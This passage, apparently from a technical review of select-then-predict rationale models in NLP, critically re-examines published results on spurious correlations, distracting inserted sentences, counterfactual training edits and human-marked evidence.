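The tests on new datasets and later text could not show whether a model relied on a spurious word, because nobody had marked which words were spurious. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding irrelevant text themselves. If they add a comma to a film review, or a sentence about a car to a hotel review, they know that a good selector should leave it out, and they can count how often the selector does so. Such tests are less realistic than tests on a new dataset, but their results are easier to interpret.

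### Punctuation that predicts the label

Chang and colleagues ran such a test on IMDB film reviews with InvRat, their model that uses environments to find stable clues. They added a comma or a full stop to the beginning of each review, using one mark mostly for positive reviews and the other mostly for negative ones. They used two halves of the training reviews as the environments. The mark matched the label 90% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. In the test set they reversed the correlation, so the mark matched the label only 10% or 30% of the time. They compared InvRat with a standard two-step model trained on the MMI criterion alone. Both models used small recurrent networks.

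| | Mark matches label | Standard model | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on validation set | 50% | 78.90 | 86.65 |
| Accuracy on test set | 10% or 30% | 72.25 | 87.05 |
| Test reviews where the rationale includes the mark | | 78.24% | 0.00% |

The standard model selected the mark in most reviews and was less accurate as a result. It did not rely on the mark alone, since it would then have got only about 20% of the test reviews right. If the validation and test reviews are equally difficult, the two accuracy figures imply that the model was right about 90% of the time when the mark matched the label and 68% of the time when it didn't.

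By the same estimate, the problem would have been hard to detect with an ordinary in-domain test. If the mark had matched the label in 80% of the test reviews, the average rate in training, the standard model would have scored about 85.6 and InvRat about 86.3.

InvRat had two advantages that developers rarely have. The correlation differed a lot between its environments, and Chang and colleagues chose the settings, including the weight of the invariance penalty and the length of training, on a validation set where the mark was random. They tuned the standard model on the same set, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a developer who can build such a set already knows which mark is spurious and could delete it. On a validation set with the training correlation, the two models would have scored almost equally well, and there would have been little reason to prefer the settings that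 ignore the mark.

### Beer reviews with correlated ratings

Chang and colleagues also tested InvRat on the natural correlation between the ratings for different aspects of a beer. They used linear regression to predict each aspect's rating from the other aspects' ratings. A small error meant that the ratings were strongly correlated. One training environment came from the quarter of reviews with the smallest errors and the other from the next quarter, with 5,000 reviews in each. The validation set came from the half with the largest errors.

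In about 1,000 other reviews, people had labelled sentences by aspect. The table gives the overlap between the rationales and these sentences as an F1 score out of 100, followed by accuracy on the validation set. Each rationale is a single span of 20 words. The middle column is for the model with a complement classifier, which penalises the selector if the label is still easy to predict from the remaining words.

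| Aspect | Standard model | With complement classifier | InvRat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.31 / 77.70 | 14.47 / 82.56 | 53.48 / 81.30 |
| Aroma | 34.25 / 78.85 | 35.81 / 82.95 | 42.62 / 81.90 |
| Palate | 21.60 / 77.10 | 22.63 / 79.75 | 48.00 / 80.45 |

InvRat chose much better words, especially for appearance. It had the highest F1 in eight of the nine combinations of aspect and rationale length (10, 20 or 30 words). Crowd workers asked to guess the aspect from the rationale alone also did best with InvRat's rationales.

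The accuracy figures are more relevant to transfer, because the models were trained on reviews with strongly correlated ratings and then classified reviews with weaker correlations. InvRat beat the standard model in all nine combinations, but only by 2.1 points on average. The model with the complement classifier matched or beat InvRat in seven of the nine, although its appearance rationales were mostly about something else. One likely reason is that remarks about other aspects still helped to predict the label in the validation set, where the correlation was weaker but still present. The planted punctuation had a much larger effect on accuracy because Chang and colleagues reversed its link to the label.

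### Identity terms and dialect in toxic tweets

Spurious correlations in toxic-language classifiers can do direct harm. If many abusive tweets in the training data mention Muslims, a classifier may also flag harmless tweets that mention them. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) applied InvRat to this problem in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, using RoBERTa on 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets.

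They trained two versions. One used word lists to divide the tweets into four environments: tweets with mentions of minority groups, offensive terms for minorities, swear words, or none of these. The other used a topic model to estimate each tweet's dialect and divided the tweets into African American English, white-aligned English, Hispanic English and other. The table shows the F1 score for toxic tweets, then the percentage of non-toxic tweets of each type that the model wrongly flagged as toxic.

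| Model | F1, all tweets | Minority groups | Offensive terms | Swear words | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Full text without the listed words | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| InvRat, word environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| InvRat, dialect environments | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

InvRat's clearest gain is on tweets that mention minority groups, where false alarms fell from 8.4% to 3.4%. Deleting the listed words made results worse on these tweets, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to an incomplete word list. However, InvRat's F1 on the same tweets fell from 90.1 to about 86 despite fewer false alarms, so it must have missed more of the toxic ones.

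The figures for offensive terms are much less certain. All the published percentages in that column, including those for earlier methods, are consistent with a test set of only 14 non-toxic tweets of this type. If so, the drop from 81.0% to 71.4% means the model flagged 10 of them instead of 11 or 12.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the environments. The dialect version reduced false alarms on tweets mentioning minority groups exactly as much as the version that had an environment for those mentions. Chuang and colleagues did not include a standard two-step model, which would have shown the effect of selecting words without the invariance penalty. They also chose the InvRat checkpoint with the fewest false alarms among those within 3% of the best F1 on the development set. They describe this rule only for InvRat, so it may account for part of the difference from the full-text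 model.

In the paper's examples, the selector tended to keep no words from obviously harmless tweets, such as one about a shark that a cyclone washed into a street, and the classifier then labelled them non-toxic. Chuang and colleagues suggest that harmless words don't predict the label reliably enough across environments to be worth keeping. But an empty rationale can also signal to the classifier that the selector has already classified the tweet as non-toxic.

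All the test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets. The study shows that InvRat can reduce known biases within that collection, but it doesn't test whether the detector works on another platform.

### Replacing the MMI criterion

InvRat keeps the MMI criterion and adds a penalty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, proposed to replace the criterion altogether, so that nobody has to divide the data into environments. Their starting point is that once we know the real reasons for a label, the rest of the text tells us nothing more about it. They therefore look for a rationale Z that makes the remaining text irrelevant, by minimising

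KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|Z))

which measures how far the prediction from the rationale is from the prediction from the full text X. They call this minimum conditional dependence (MCD). They prove that the remaining text is irrelevant exactly when the rationale contains all the direct causes of the label, provided the label itself has no effect on the text. A separate length penalty keeps the rationale short.

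However, the average of this divergence equals H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X). The selector can't change H(Y|X), so minimising the divergence means minimising H(Y|Z), which is what MMI does. With exact probabilities and the same length limit, MCD and MMI therefore have the same best rationale. Any advantage of MCD must come from its training procedure. MCD trains its classifier on full texts as well as rationales, and it trains its selector to match the full-text prediction instead of the label.

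A year later, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, turned the idea around. Their criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), selects the words whose removal changes the prediction most. Here X₋Z is the text without the rationale:

maximise KL(P(Y|X) ‖ P(Y|X₋Z))

They illustrate the spurious correlation with a brand's reputation, which makes both the appearance and the taste of a beer likely to be good. The label follows the appearance remark 90% of the time. The taste remark has no direct link to the label, but it still matches it 75.6% of the time. Calculated in bits, the two criteria value the remarks as follows:

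| Selected | Information in the rationale (MMI) | Information lost by removing it (MRD) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 0 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.20 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Both remarks | 0.53 | 0.53 |

If the selector can pick only one remark, both criteria score appearance above taste. The argument for MRD is that the two differ during training. Under MMI, a selector that starts with irrelevant text can improve its score by switching to the taste remark, and may get stuck there. Under MRD, only switching to the appearance remark improves the score.

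The table also shows a weakness of MRD. If the length limit leaves room for a second remark, MRD rewards adding the taste remark, because it becomes informative once the appearance remark is removed. MMI does not reward adding it in this example.

MRD also relies on the label having no effect on the text. In the earlier example from Chang and colleagues, the smell score partly determines the overall verdict. The numbers there are symmetrical, so removing the verdict loses exactly as much information as removing the smell remark, and MRD can't distinguish the cause from the effect.

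### Better rationales, but on the same datasets

Both papers evaluate their methods mainly by overlap with human markings on beer and hotel reviews, and MCD and MRD do well by this measure. MRD beat MCD in all 18 combinations of dataset and rationale length, by 2.3 points on average and 10.4 at most. But the comparison with older methods depends heavily on who trained those older methods. The next table gives F1 for beer appearance with rationales of 20 words or about 20% of the text.

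| Published in | Standard model | InvRat | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvRat paper (2020) | 12.3 | 53.5 | – | – |
| MCD paper (2023) | 42.0 | 62.8 | 82.3 | – |
| MRD paper (2024) | 73.5 | 62.8 | 82.3 | 84.1 |

The standard model went from 41 points behind InvRat to 11 points ahead of it. In the 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues copied both models' scores from another publication. In 2024, they trained the standard model themselves but again copied InvRat's scores. Their standard model beat those scores in all nine combinations for beer.

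The training conditions differ, so this doesn't prove that InvRat is worse. Chang and colleagues used 10,000 reviews with especially strong correlations, while the later papers drew on the whole original collection. People marked 18.5% of the words in the annotated reviews as relevant to appearance, so selecting words at random would give a precision of about 18.5%. Chang and colleagues' standard model did worse than that, at 13.5%, while the 2024 version reached 70.0%. Much of InvRat's apparent advantage may therefore come from a baseline that did exceptionally badly under one set of conditions.

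Neither paper tests a model on another dataset. In the MCD paper, better rationales made little difference to accuracy. MCD had a higher overlap than its closest competitor, a model whose selector and classifier share an encoder, in all nine beer combinations, but higher accuracy in only four. The MRD paper doesn't report accuracy. Its classifier trains on full texts and on texts without the rationale, so it never learns to predict from a rationale, and a select-then-predict model would need another classifier. The overlap scores also come mostly from one class, since only 13 of the 936 annotated appearance reviews are negative.

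The MCD paper includes a controlled test in which the selector was first taught to signal the label through its choice of words. Before the main training, Liu and colleagues trained the selector to keep the first word of positive reviews and drop the first word of negative ones. They stopped when this signal was right about 65%, 70% or 75% of the time, then trained the whole model as usual. The test used palate labels and the version of the beer review data with weaker correlations between ratings.

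| Strength of the planted code | Standard model: overlap F1 | Accuracy | MCD: overlap F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 65% | 42.7 | 83.9 | 62.6 | 84.6 |
| about 70% | 10.8 | 84.1 | 61.4 | 81.1 |
| about 75% | 8.8 | 87.6 | 63.1 | 84.2 |

As the code got stronger, the standard model's accuracy rose but its rationales became nearly useless, while MCD's rationales stayed about the same. This supports the earlier theoretical point that a code can't be detected from accuracy. It is also better evidence for MCD than the comparisons that use scores copied from earlier publications, although the standard model's figures here were also copied from one.

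### A distracting sentence

Chen and colleagues tested whether the selector keeps an irrelevant sentence added to a text from reaching the classifier. They compared their BERT versions of VIB and SPECTRA with a BERT model given the full text. None of the models in the main comparison was trained on texts with such additions.

The researchers tried three kinds of additions. Random words and random sentences from Wikipedia lowered scores by only one or two points, even for the full-text model. The third kind was a sentence written to mislead without changing the correct label. For fact-checking, they created this sentence by changing words in the claim. For example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to a passage about whether Jennifer Lopez was married. For reviews, they added an opinion about something irrelevant with the opposite sentiment, such as a complaint about tea in a favourable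 beer review.

The table gives scores before and after adding the misleading sentence, averaged over placing it at the beginning and at the end. The scores are accuracy for all tasks except SQuAD, which uses the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

| Task | Share kept | Full-text BERT | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, checking claims | 40% of sentences | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
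| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 20% of sentences | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD, finding an answer in a passage | 70% of sentences | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer, appearance | 10% of words | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 15% of words | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because they lose fewer points under attack. The strongest case is beer, where the full-text model lost 34.3 points and SPECTRA lost only 5.7. But a model can also lose fewer points because it started with a lower score. After the attack, the full-text model still had the best score on SQuAD, and all three models were within a point of one another on MultiRC. Selecting a rationale led to a clearly better final score only on beer and, for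 VIB, on FEVER.

Some of the protection may also come from simply leaving out text. A selector that keeps 40% of the sentences at random would keep the added one only 40% of the time. On FEVER, VIB selected the added sentence in about 56% of the passages when it came first. On MultiRC, it selected the added sentence 35.8% of the time but kept only about 20% of all sentences. So on these two tasks VIB selected the misleading sentence more often than chance, and the classifier benefited mainly because it received less text. The study doesn't include a baseline with randomly selected sentences, which would show how much of the protection comes from shortening the text.

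VIB's accuracy on the same FEVER test depended on what it selected. It was 91.1% when VIB selected the real evidence and left out the added sentence, and 73.6% when it selected the added sentence and left out the evidence. Some of that difference may arise because evidence is easier to find in passages that are also easier to classify.

### Why the hotel reviews went wrong

On hotel reviews, selecting a rationale made the attack more effective. The full-text model lost 20.2 points, while SPECTRA lost 43.2 and fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues traced this to the attack's wording. They added sentences of the form "My car is dirty" and checked whether VIB selected the adjective. VIB selected "dirty" and "clean" 98.5% of the time, but "old" and "new" only 50% of the time. In beer reviews, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea 20.5% of the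 time.

The hotel labels are about cleanliness, so the selector has learned to find words like "dirty". It apparently selects them regardless of what is dirty. A full-text model also receives "dirty", but along with all the remarks about the spotless bathroom. When a selector passes on only 15% of the words, one misleading adjective makes up much more of the classifier's input. This would explain why the full-text model was less affected, although the study doesn't test this directly.

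The usual measures of rationale quality barely reflected this failure. VIB's overlap with human markings on hotel reviews fell from 23.5 to 22.6, and SPECTRA's from 19.5 to 18.3. VIB selected only 18.4% of the added words, but that is about one word in a five-word sentence such as "My car is very filthy", and that word can be "filthy". A model can also be robust with low overlap. SPECTRA lost very little on beer reviews, where its overlap score was only 28.6. These results are a reason for caution about MCD and MRD, since overlap is the main evidence for both.

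The position of the added sentence mattered almost as much as its wording. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first. The effect on FEVER was in the same direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned a bias towards certain positions from the training data, as full-text models do. The averages in the table above therefore combine a mild attack with a severe one. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* reports that inserted words can also change the rationale without changing the prediction.

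### Teaching the selector what to keep and what to ignore

Training the selector on passages that people had marked as evidence made VIB more vulnerable to added sentences on the three tasks Chen and colleagues tested. Performance losses under attack grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER, from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD. The selector found the human-marked evidence more often, but it also selected the added sentence more often (58.7% of the time on MultiRC, up from 35.8%). A plausible reason is that the researchers made the added sentence resemble the claim or question, as real evidence often does.

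The supervised models started with higher scores and the attack removed that advantage, so despite their larger losses they ended about level with the unsupervised ones. On SQuAD, supervision raised VIB's score on the original texts from 77.1 to 86.5, but under attack both versions scored 56.5. They also ended level on MultiRC, and on FEVER the supervised model was about a point behind. So human markings improved accuracy on normal text but didn't make the models more robust.

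Training the selector with examples of what to ignore worked better. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences at random positions in each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. These sentences were unrelated to the topic and did not imitate the attack. The table compares scores before and after the misleading sentence is added, with and without this training. The full-text model in the table has a second output that learns to mark the human-selected evidence, but it still uses the whole text to make its prediction.

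| Model | FEVER | FEVER, with inserted sentences in training | MultiRC | MultiRC, with inserted sentences in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 87.8 → 82.6 | 87.6 → 87.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 65.8 → 65.5 |
| VIB with human markings | 90.2 → 81.4 | 90.0 → 86.1 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 70.3 → 65.7 |
| Full text with human markings | 91.9 → 77.1 | 91.8 → 78.7 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 69.3 → 64.8 |

On FEVER, the training nearly eliminated VIB's drop in performance and barely reduced its performance on the original texts. VIB selected the misleading sentence in 56% of the passages before the training and in 9% after it. For the version with human markings, the share fell from 88% to 30%.

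The selector may have learned to detect sentences that don't belong in the passage. That would explain why training with unrelated Wikipedia text helped it handle a misleading sentence about Jason Bourne. It would also mean the training helps less on a new dataset such as restaurant reviews, where every sentence belongs and the difficulty is unfamiliar vocabulary.

The full-text model improved much less on FEVER, where its loss fell only from 14.8 to 13.1 points. Its classifier still read the added sentence, even if the model had learned not to mark that sentence as evidence. This result is the study's most direct evidence that the two-step design itself can protect a classifier, provided the selector has learned what to leave out. The MultiRC results are less clear, because the full-text model's loss there fell from 7.5 to 4.5 points, about the same as the supervised VIB's remaining loss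 of 4.6 points.

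## Training changes meant to make rationale models transfer

Training with inserted sentences taught VIB to leave out text that didn't belong, but its training and test passages came from the same datasets. To work on a new dataset, a model needs to rely on words that mean the same thing there. Researchers have tried to teach this by adding edited texts with a different label to the training data, and by showing the model which words people consider evidence.

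### Training on edited reviews

A counterfactual text is a training example changed just enough to give it a different label. If "The acting is superb" is positive and "The acting is dreadful" is negative, "acting" can't explain the difference. A selector trained on many such pairs should learn to prefer "superb" and "dreadful" to words that merely tend to occur in one kind of review.

Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, generated such texts automatically and used them to train SPECTRA, the deterministic rationale model with a word budget:

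1. They trained a SPECTRA model on the original reviews with a budget of 30% of the words.
2. They trained an editor, a small T5 language model, to restore the words that SPECTRA had selected, given the rest of the review and its true label.
3. They gave the editor the opposite label, so that it filled the gaps with words to match.
4. They trained a new SPECTRA model on the original and edited reviews together.

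The edits are fairly rough. The editor turned a favourable review into "This is the worst film of a talented young director/producer." A separate classifier assigned the intended label to 76% of the generated film reviews, compared with 93% of the edits written by people.

The loss for the new SPECTRA model is

CE(original) + α · CE(edited) + λ · (‖z − z\*‖² + ‖z̃ − z̃\*‖²)

CE is the cross-entropy, and z and z̃ are the new selector's word weights for the original and edited review. The target z\* is the first SPECTRA model's selection, and z̃\* marks the words that the editor inserted or replaced. Suppose the first model selected only "superb" from "The acting is superb", and the new selector gives "acting" a weight of 0.3 and "superb" 0.8. The penalty for this review is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. If the editor changed the review to "The acting is truly dreadful" and the selector gives "truly"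 a weight of 0.5 and "dreadful" 1, the penalty increases by 0.25. The budget for the edited review doubles because the editor replaced one word with two.

This penalty, which the researchers call agreement regularisation, pulls each rationale towards a target that depends on the first model's choices, rather than comparing the two rationales with each other. The method could therefore pass on a spurious correlation. If the first model had selected "Iran" as evidence of a negative review, the editor would have replaced "Iran", and the penalty would have trained the new selector to keep it.

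The table gives accuracy for models trained on IMDB, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets. People wrote the edits in both edited test sets.

| Test set | Original reviews only | With human edits | With generated edits | Generated edits and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (in-domain) | 91.1 (0.3) | 90.9 (0.5) | 90.8 (0.2) | 91.2 (0.5) |
| IMDB, revised reviews | 91.4 (0.8) | 92.9 (0.9) | 91.6 (1.3) | 92.9 (0.5) |
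| IMDB, contrast set | 88.5 (0.9) | 90.4 (1.6) | 89.2 (0.4) | 89.7 (1.1) |
| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews | 76.5 (1.6) | 76.6 (1.5) | 76.7 (1.0) | 77.3 (2.3) |
| SST | 79.8 (1.6) | 80.7 (1.3) | 80.6 (0.6) | 81.1 (2.4) |
| Amazon | 86.0 (0.7) | 86.3 (1.0) | 86.4 (0.6) | 86.8 (0.8) |
| Yelp | 88.5 (0.7) | 89.1 (1.2) | 89.1 (0.5) | 89.3 (0.7) |

The full method has the highest score in the table on all four unseen datasets, but it gains only 0.8 to 1.3 points over training on the original reviews. If the runs are independent, none of these gains reaches two standard errors. The 1.5-point gain on the revised reviews is about 3.5 standard errors, so the evidence that the method helps is stronger for revised reviews than for new datasets.

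A much simpler change did about as well. Treviso and colleagues added generated edits equal to 4% of the training set, about 900 reviews, after using a classifier to remove those with the wrong label. Training with these edits but without the penalty beat the full method on every unseen dataset except SST, and accuracy on Yelp reached 89.8. With 8%, Yelp accuracy fell to 88.2, slightly below the original model. The drop looks more like noise than evidence that 4% is best, and choosing the share from the test scores would overstate the gain.

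The researchers also tested the method on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On human-revised pairs, the full method lowered accuracy from 71.1 to 67.0, although edited training texts should help with this kind of test. Training on the same generated pairs without the penalty gave 71.6, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Its weight was 100 times as high as for film reviews. On MNLI, which has the same task with more varied texts, accuracy changed by less than half a point.

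The penalty seems to have changed what the selector keeps. When an editor rewrote the selected words in film reviews, the model's prediction changed 86.4% of the time, up from 81.2%. This is a favourable test, since the penalty trains the selector to keep words an editor would change.

These comparisons include only rationale models. Without a full-text T5 trained on the same edits, we can't tell whether the edits reduce the performance lost by selecting words or would help any classifier equally.

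### Training on words that people marked

Training with human markings made VIB more vulnerable to added sentences, but it may still help on new datasets. The main tests of this use classifiers that read the full text and are trained to match their explanations more closely to the human markings. These tests are only indirect evidence about select-then-predict models, because they can show whether training with markings leads a classifier to use better evidence, but not whether it can predict accurately from that evidence alone.

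Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, used the loss

L_task + λ · Φ(r̂, r)

L_task is the usual classification loss, r̂ contains the attribution scores, and r is 1 for the words that people marked and 0 for the rest. The function Φ measures the difference between r̂ and r. If Φ is mean absolute error and people marked only "superb", scores of 0.1 for "the", 0.3 for "acting" and 0.6 for "superb" give a penalty of (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.27.

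The model is BigBird, a BERT-like model for long texts, trained on SST and tested on other reviews. The table gives accuracy with standard deviations over three runs. Attribution scores were computed as input times gradient. The order loss requires only that marked words score higher than unmarked ones. In the word-list version, any word in two existing sentiment dictionaries counts as marked, so nobody has to mark individual texts.

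| Training | SST (in-domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 (0.8) | 90.7 (1.4) | 92.1 (2.7) | 89.8 (6.8) |
| Human markings, absolute error | 94.1 (0.4) | 92.0 (0.3) | 94.6 (0.3) | 95.5 (1.3) |
| Word list, absolute error | 94.5 (0.6) | 92.0 (0.5) | 94.1 (0.9) | 95.8 (1.0) |
| Human markings, order loss | 94.4 (0.1) | 89.5 (2.7) | 88.0 (6.4) | 84.5 (10.2) |

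All four versions score within half a point of each other on SST, but they differ by up to 11 points on Movies. A developer who checked only in-domain accuracy would therefore not have seen the problem with the order loss.

Joshi and colleagues describe the gains with absolute error as statistically significant. But the same type of test, calculated from the published means and deviations with three runs per model, gives p-values of about 0.12 to 0.15 for human markings on the three unseen review datasets. The p-values are this high mainly because the scores of the model trained on labels alone varied so much between runs. On Movies, for example, runs of 94.0, 93.5 and 82.0 would produce its published mean and deviation. The markings may mostly have prevented an occasional bad run, which would still be useful.

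The evidence from edited reviews is a little stronger. The share of IMDB reviews that the model classified correctly in both original and edited form rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with human markings, and to 83.5% with the word list. So for sentiment, a general word list worked about as well as marking each sentence by hand. The list would help a model select "superb" in any domain, but probably not "smoky" in a pizza review.

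Marking every training sentence may also be unnecessary. With markings for only 5% of SST, about 350 sentences, the model reached 92.4 on Amazon, 94.3 on Yelp and 96.5 on Movies. These were the sentences whose highest attribution score from the original model was lowest. With 5% chosen at random, the scores were 91.6, 93.4 and 92.4. Crowd workers took an average of 110 seconds to highlight a sentence, so 350 sentences would take about 11 hours. Oddly, marking 15% or 50% generally gave worse results than marking 5%, which is another reason not to trust small differences between these runs.

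The largest gain was on MNLI after training on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human markings. The order loss, which was the worst choice for reviews, raised macro-F1 on MNLI from 46.2 to 55.3. But the model trained on labels alone was weak, scoring only 76.2 on e-SNLI. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) started from a model that scored 90.5 on e-SNLI and 74.8 on MNLI. Adding human markings and two other training terms lowered its MNLI score slightly, to 74.1. The two studies used different methods, but markings may help mainly when the original model is weak.

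### Training for sufficiency itself

The two other terms in REFER come from Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIREX*. Their loss rewards sufficiency and comprehensiveness as well as agreement with human markings. Leaving out constants, it is

CE(full) + α_s · max(CE(rationale) − CE(full), −m_s) + α_c · max(CE(full) − CE(rest), −m_c) + α_p · L_marked

The margins m_s and m_c limit how far the two middle terms can fall, and L_marked measures disagreement with the human markings. Suppose the classifier's loss is 0.2 on the full text, 0.5 on the rationale and 0.3 on the rest of the text. With margins of 1, the sufficiency term is 0.3 and the comprehensiveness term is −0.1. Training then pushes the classifier to do better with the rationale and worse without it.

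In the version of UNIREX that uses separate networks to select words and classify text, the selector learns only from human annotations, because gradients can't pass through the choice of top-scoring words. Training therefore makes the classifier rely on the selected words, rather than teaching the selector which words the classifier already relies on.

REFER trains both networks with these terms by estimating the missing gradient. It selects words once with the current scores and once with scores shifted in the direction that should reduce the loss, then uses the difference between the selections as the gradient. If only one word can be selected, and it is "plot" before the shift but "superb" after it, the update lowers the score for "plot" and raises the score for "superb".

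The next table compares each model with and without the extra training terms. UNIREX was trained on SST and REFER on e-SNLI. The model's confidence should drop only a little when the input is cut down to the rationale, and a lot when the rationale is removed.

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Confidence lost with only the rationale | Confidence lost without the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIREX: SST (in-domain) | 93.8 → 93.8 | 0.26 → 0.17 | 0.12 → 0.32 |
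| UNIREX: Yelp | 92.5 → 92.4 | 0.22 → 0.10 | 0.07 → 0.27 |
| UNIREX: Amazon | 91.1 → 89.4 | 0.22 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| REFER: e-SNLI (in-domain) | 90.5 → 90.3 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| REFER: MNLI | 74.7 → 74.1 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| REFER: HANS | 67.1 → 66.1 | 0.31 → 0.07 | 0.27 → 0.32 |
| REFER: MNLI, edited to change the label | 82.7 → 82.1 | 0.23 → 0.09 | 0.21 → 0.32 |

The faithfulness scores improve on every dataset, including the unseen ones, but accuracy doesn't. REFER claims better out-of-domain accuracy in its abstract, yet the only gain in this comparison was one more correct answer on a sample of 50 MNLI pairs.

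Some of the improvement in faithfulness comes from weak baselines. UNIREX's baseline used integrated gradients with only three steps along the path, to save computing time. REFER's baseline may be little better than random, because its word-picking network gets no training signal without the extra terms.

Training on a score can also raise it without improving the explanations. Chan and colleagues trained one model with randomly chosen words in place of rationales. On Yelp, removing random words then lowered this model's confidence by 0.13, while removing the ordinary model's top-ranked words lowered its confidence by 0.07. The random words did worse on sufficiency, though, so the choice of words still matters.

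UNIREX's faithfulness scores even carried over to other tasks. On hate speech, the sentiment model with the extra terms had an F1 of only 10, but its confidence fell by just 0.12 when it was given only the rationale, less than on SST. The researchers take this as evidence that faithfulness doesn't depend on accuracy. If so, a developer can't use these scores to judge whether the model works on the new text.

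The two studies also differ on how many markings are needed. UNIREX reached an overlap score of about 0.75 with markings for 0.5% of SST, around 35 sentences, compared with 0.86 with all the markings. REFER needed markings for half its training data to match its results with full supervision. Both results measure agreement with people on familiar text, so they don't show how many markings would help on a new dataset.

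Both losses train the classifier on rationales as well as full texts, so a researcher could turn these models into select-then-predict models by giving the classifier only the rationale at test time. Neither paper reports accuracy on the unseen datasets with rationale-only input.

Chan and colleagues trained two real select-then-predict models, FRESH and A2R, with human markings but left them out of the transfer test. A2R's rationales agreed well with the markings on SST. But when five people tried to guess its predictions for 50 sentences from the highlighted words, they were right only 41% of the time. The researchers explain that A2R often predicted the wrong label, so people who guessed from a rationale that looked right to them chose a different label from the model's.

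### Large language models as selectors or annotators

A large language model could replace the selector by copying the evidence from a review and passing it to a separate classifier. It could also mark evidence in the training texts in place of crowd workers. In ER-TEST, a sentiment dictionary worked about as well as human markings, so imperfect markings from a language model might be good enough, including for tasks without a ready-made dictionary.

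However, out-of-domain results for such a two-step system are hard to find. The Llama comparison by Liu and colleagues used test reviews from the same sources as the training texts, so it doesn't measure out-of-domain performance.

If a language model selects the rationale by quoting from a review, the label has to come from a classifier, or a fresh call to the same model, that receives only the quotation. Asking for the quotation and label in the same answer is not select-then-predict, because the full review is still in the model's context when it produces the label, even if the quotation comes first. The model might quote "acting is superb" but answer "positive" because of "happily watch it again".

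A program should also check that the quoted words occur in the review. Otherwise the selector could pass on the label by writing "a clearly positive review" as its evidence.

Even when a language model extracts exact quotations, its selection can determine the predicted label, as with FRESH. For example, it could quote only the praise from a mixed review. High accuracy on a new dataset would then mainly show that the language model can classify the full review. One possible control is to have it extract the best evidence for each label and let the classifier choose between them, so that the language model can't determine the answer by omitting evidence for one label.

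### What each method needs and what its baseline can show

| Method | Extra training material | Input for the prediction | Baseline in the transfer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | edited texts, generated automatically | rationale only | same rationale model without the edits |
| ER-TEST | human markings or a word list | full text | same full-text model without them |
| UNIREX | human markings | full text | full-text model with post-hoc explanations |
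| REFER | human markings | full text | same model without the extra terms |

CREST requires the least human work for a new task, since it needs only labelled texts and computing time. Human markings take more work, though a few hundred sentences or a word list may be enough for sentiment. Invariant training also needs no human markings, but someone has to find useful environments.

None of these baselines shows whether a training change narrows the accuracy gap on new text between a full-text model and a rationale model, which predicts only from the words it selects. Measuring that would take four models: a full-text model and a rationale model, each trained with and without the change. Suppose training on edited reviews raises the rationale model's accuracy on an unseen dataset from 80% to 82%. If it also raises the full-text model's accuracy from 88% to 90%, the gap is still eight points,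 and the edits have improved the training data for both models. If the full-text model stays at 88%, the gap has narrowed to six points.
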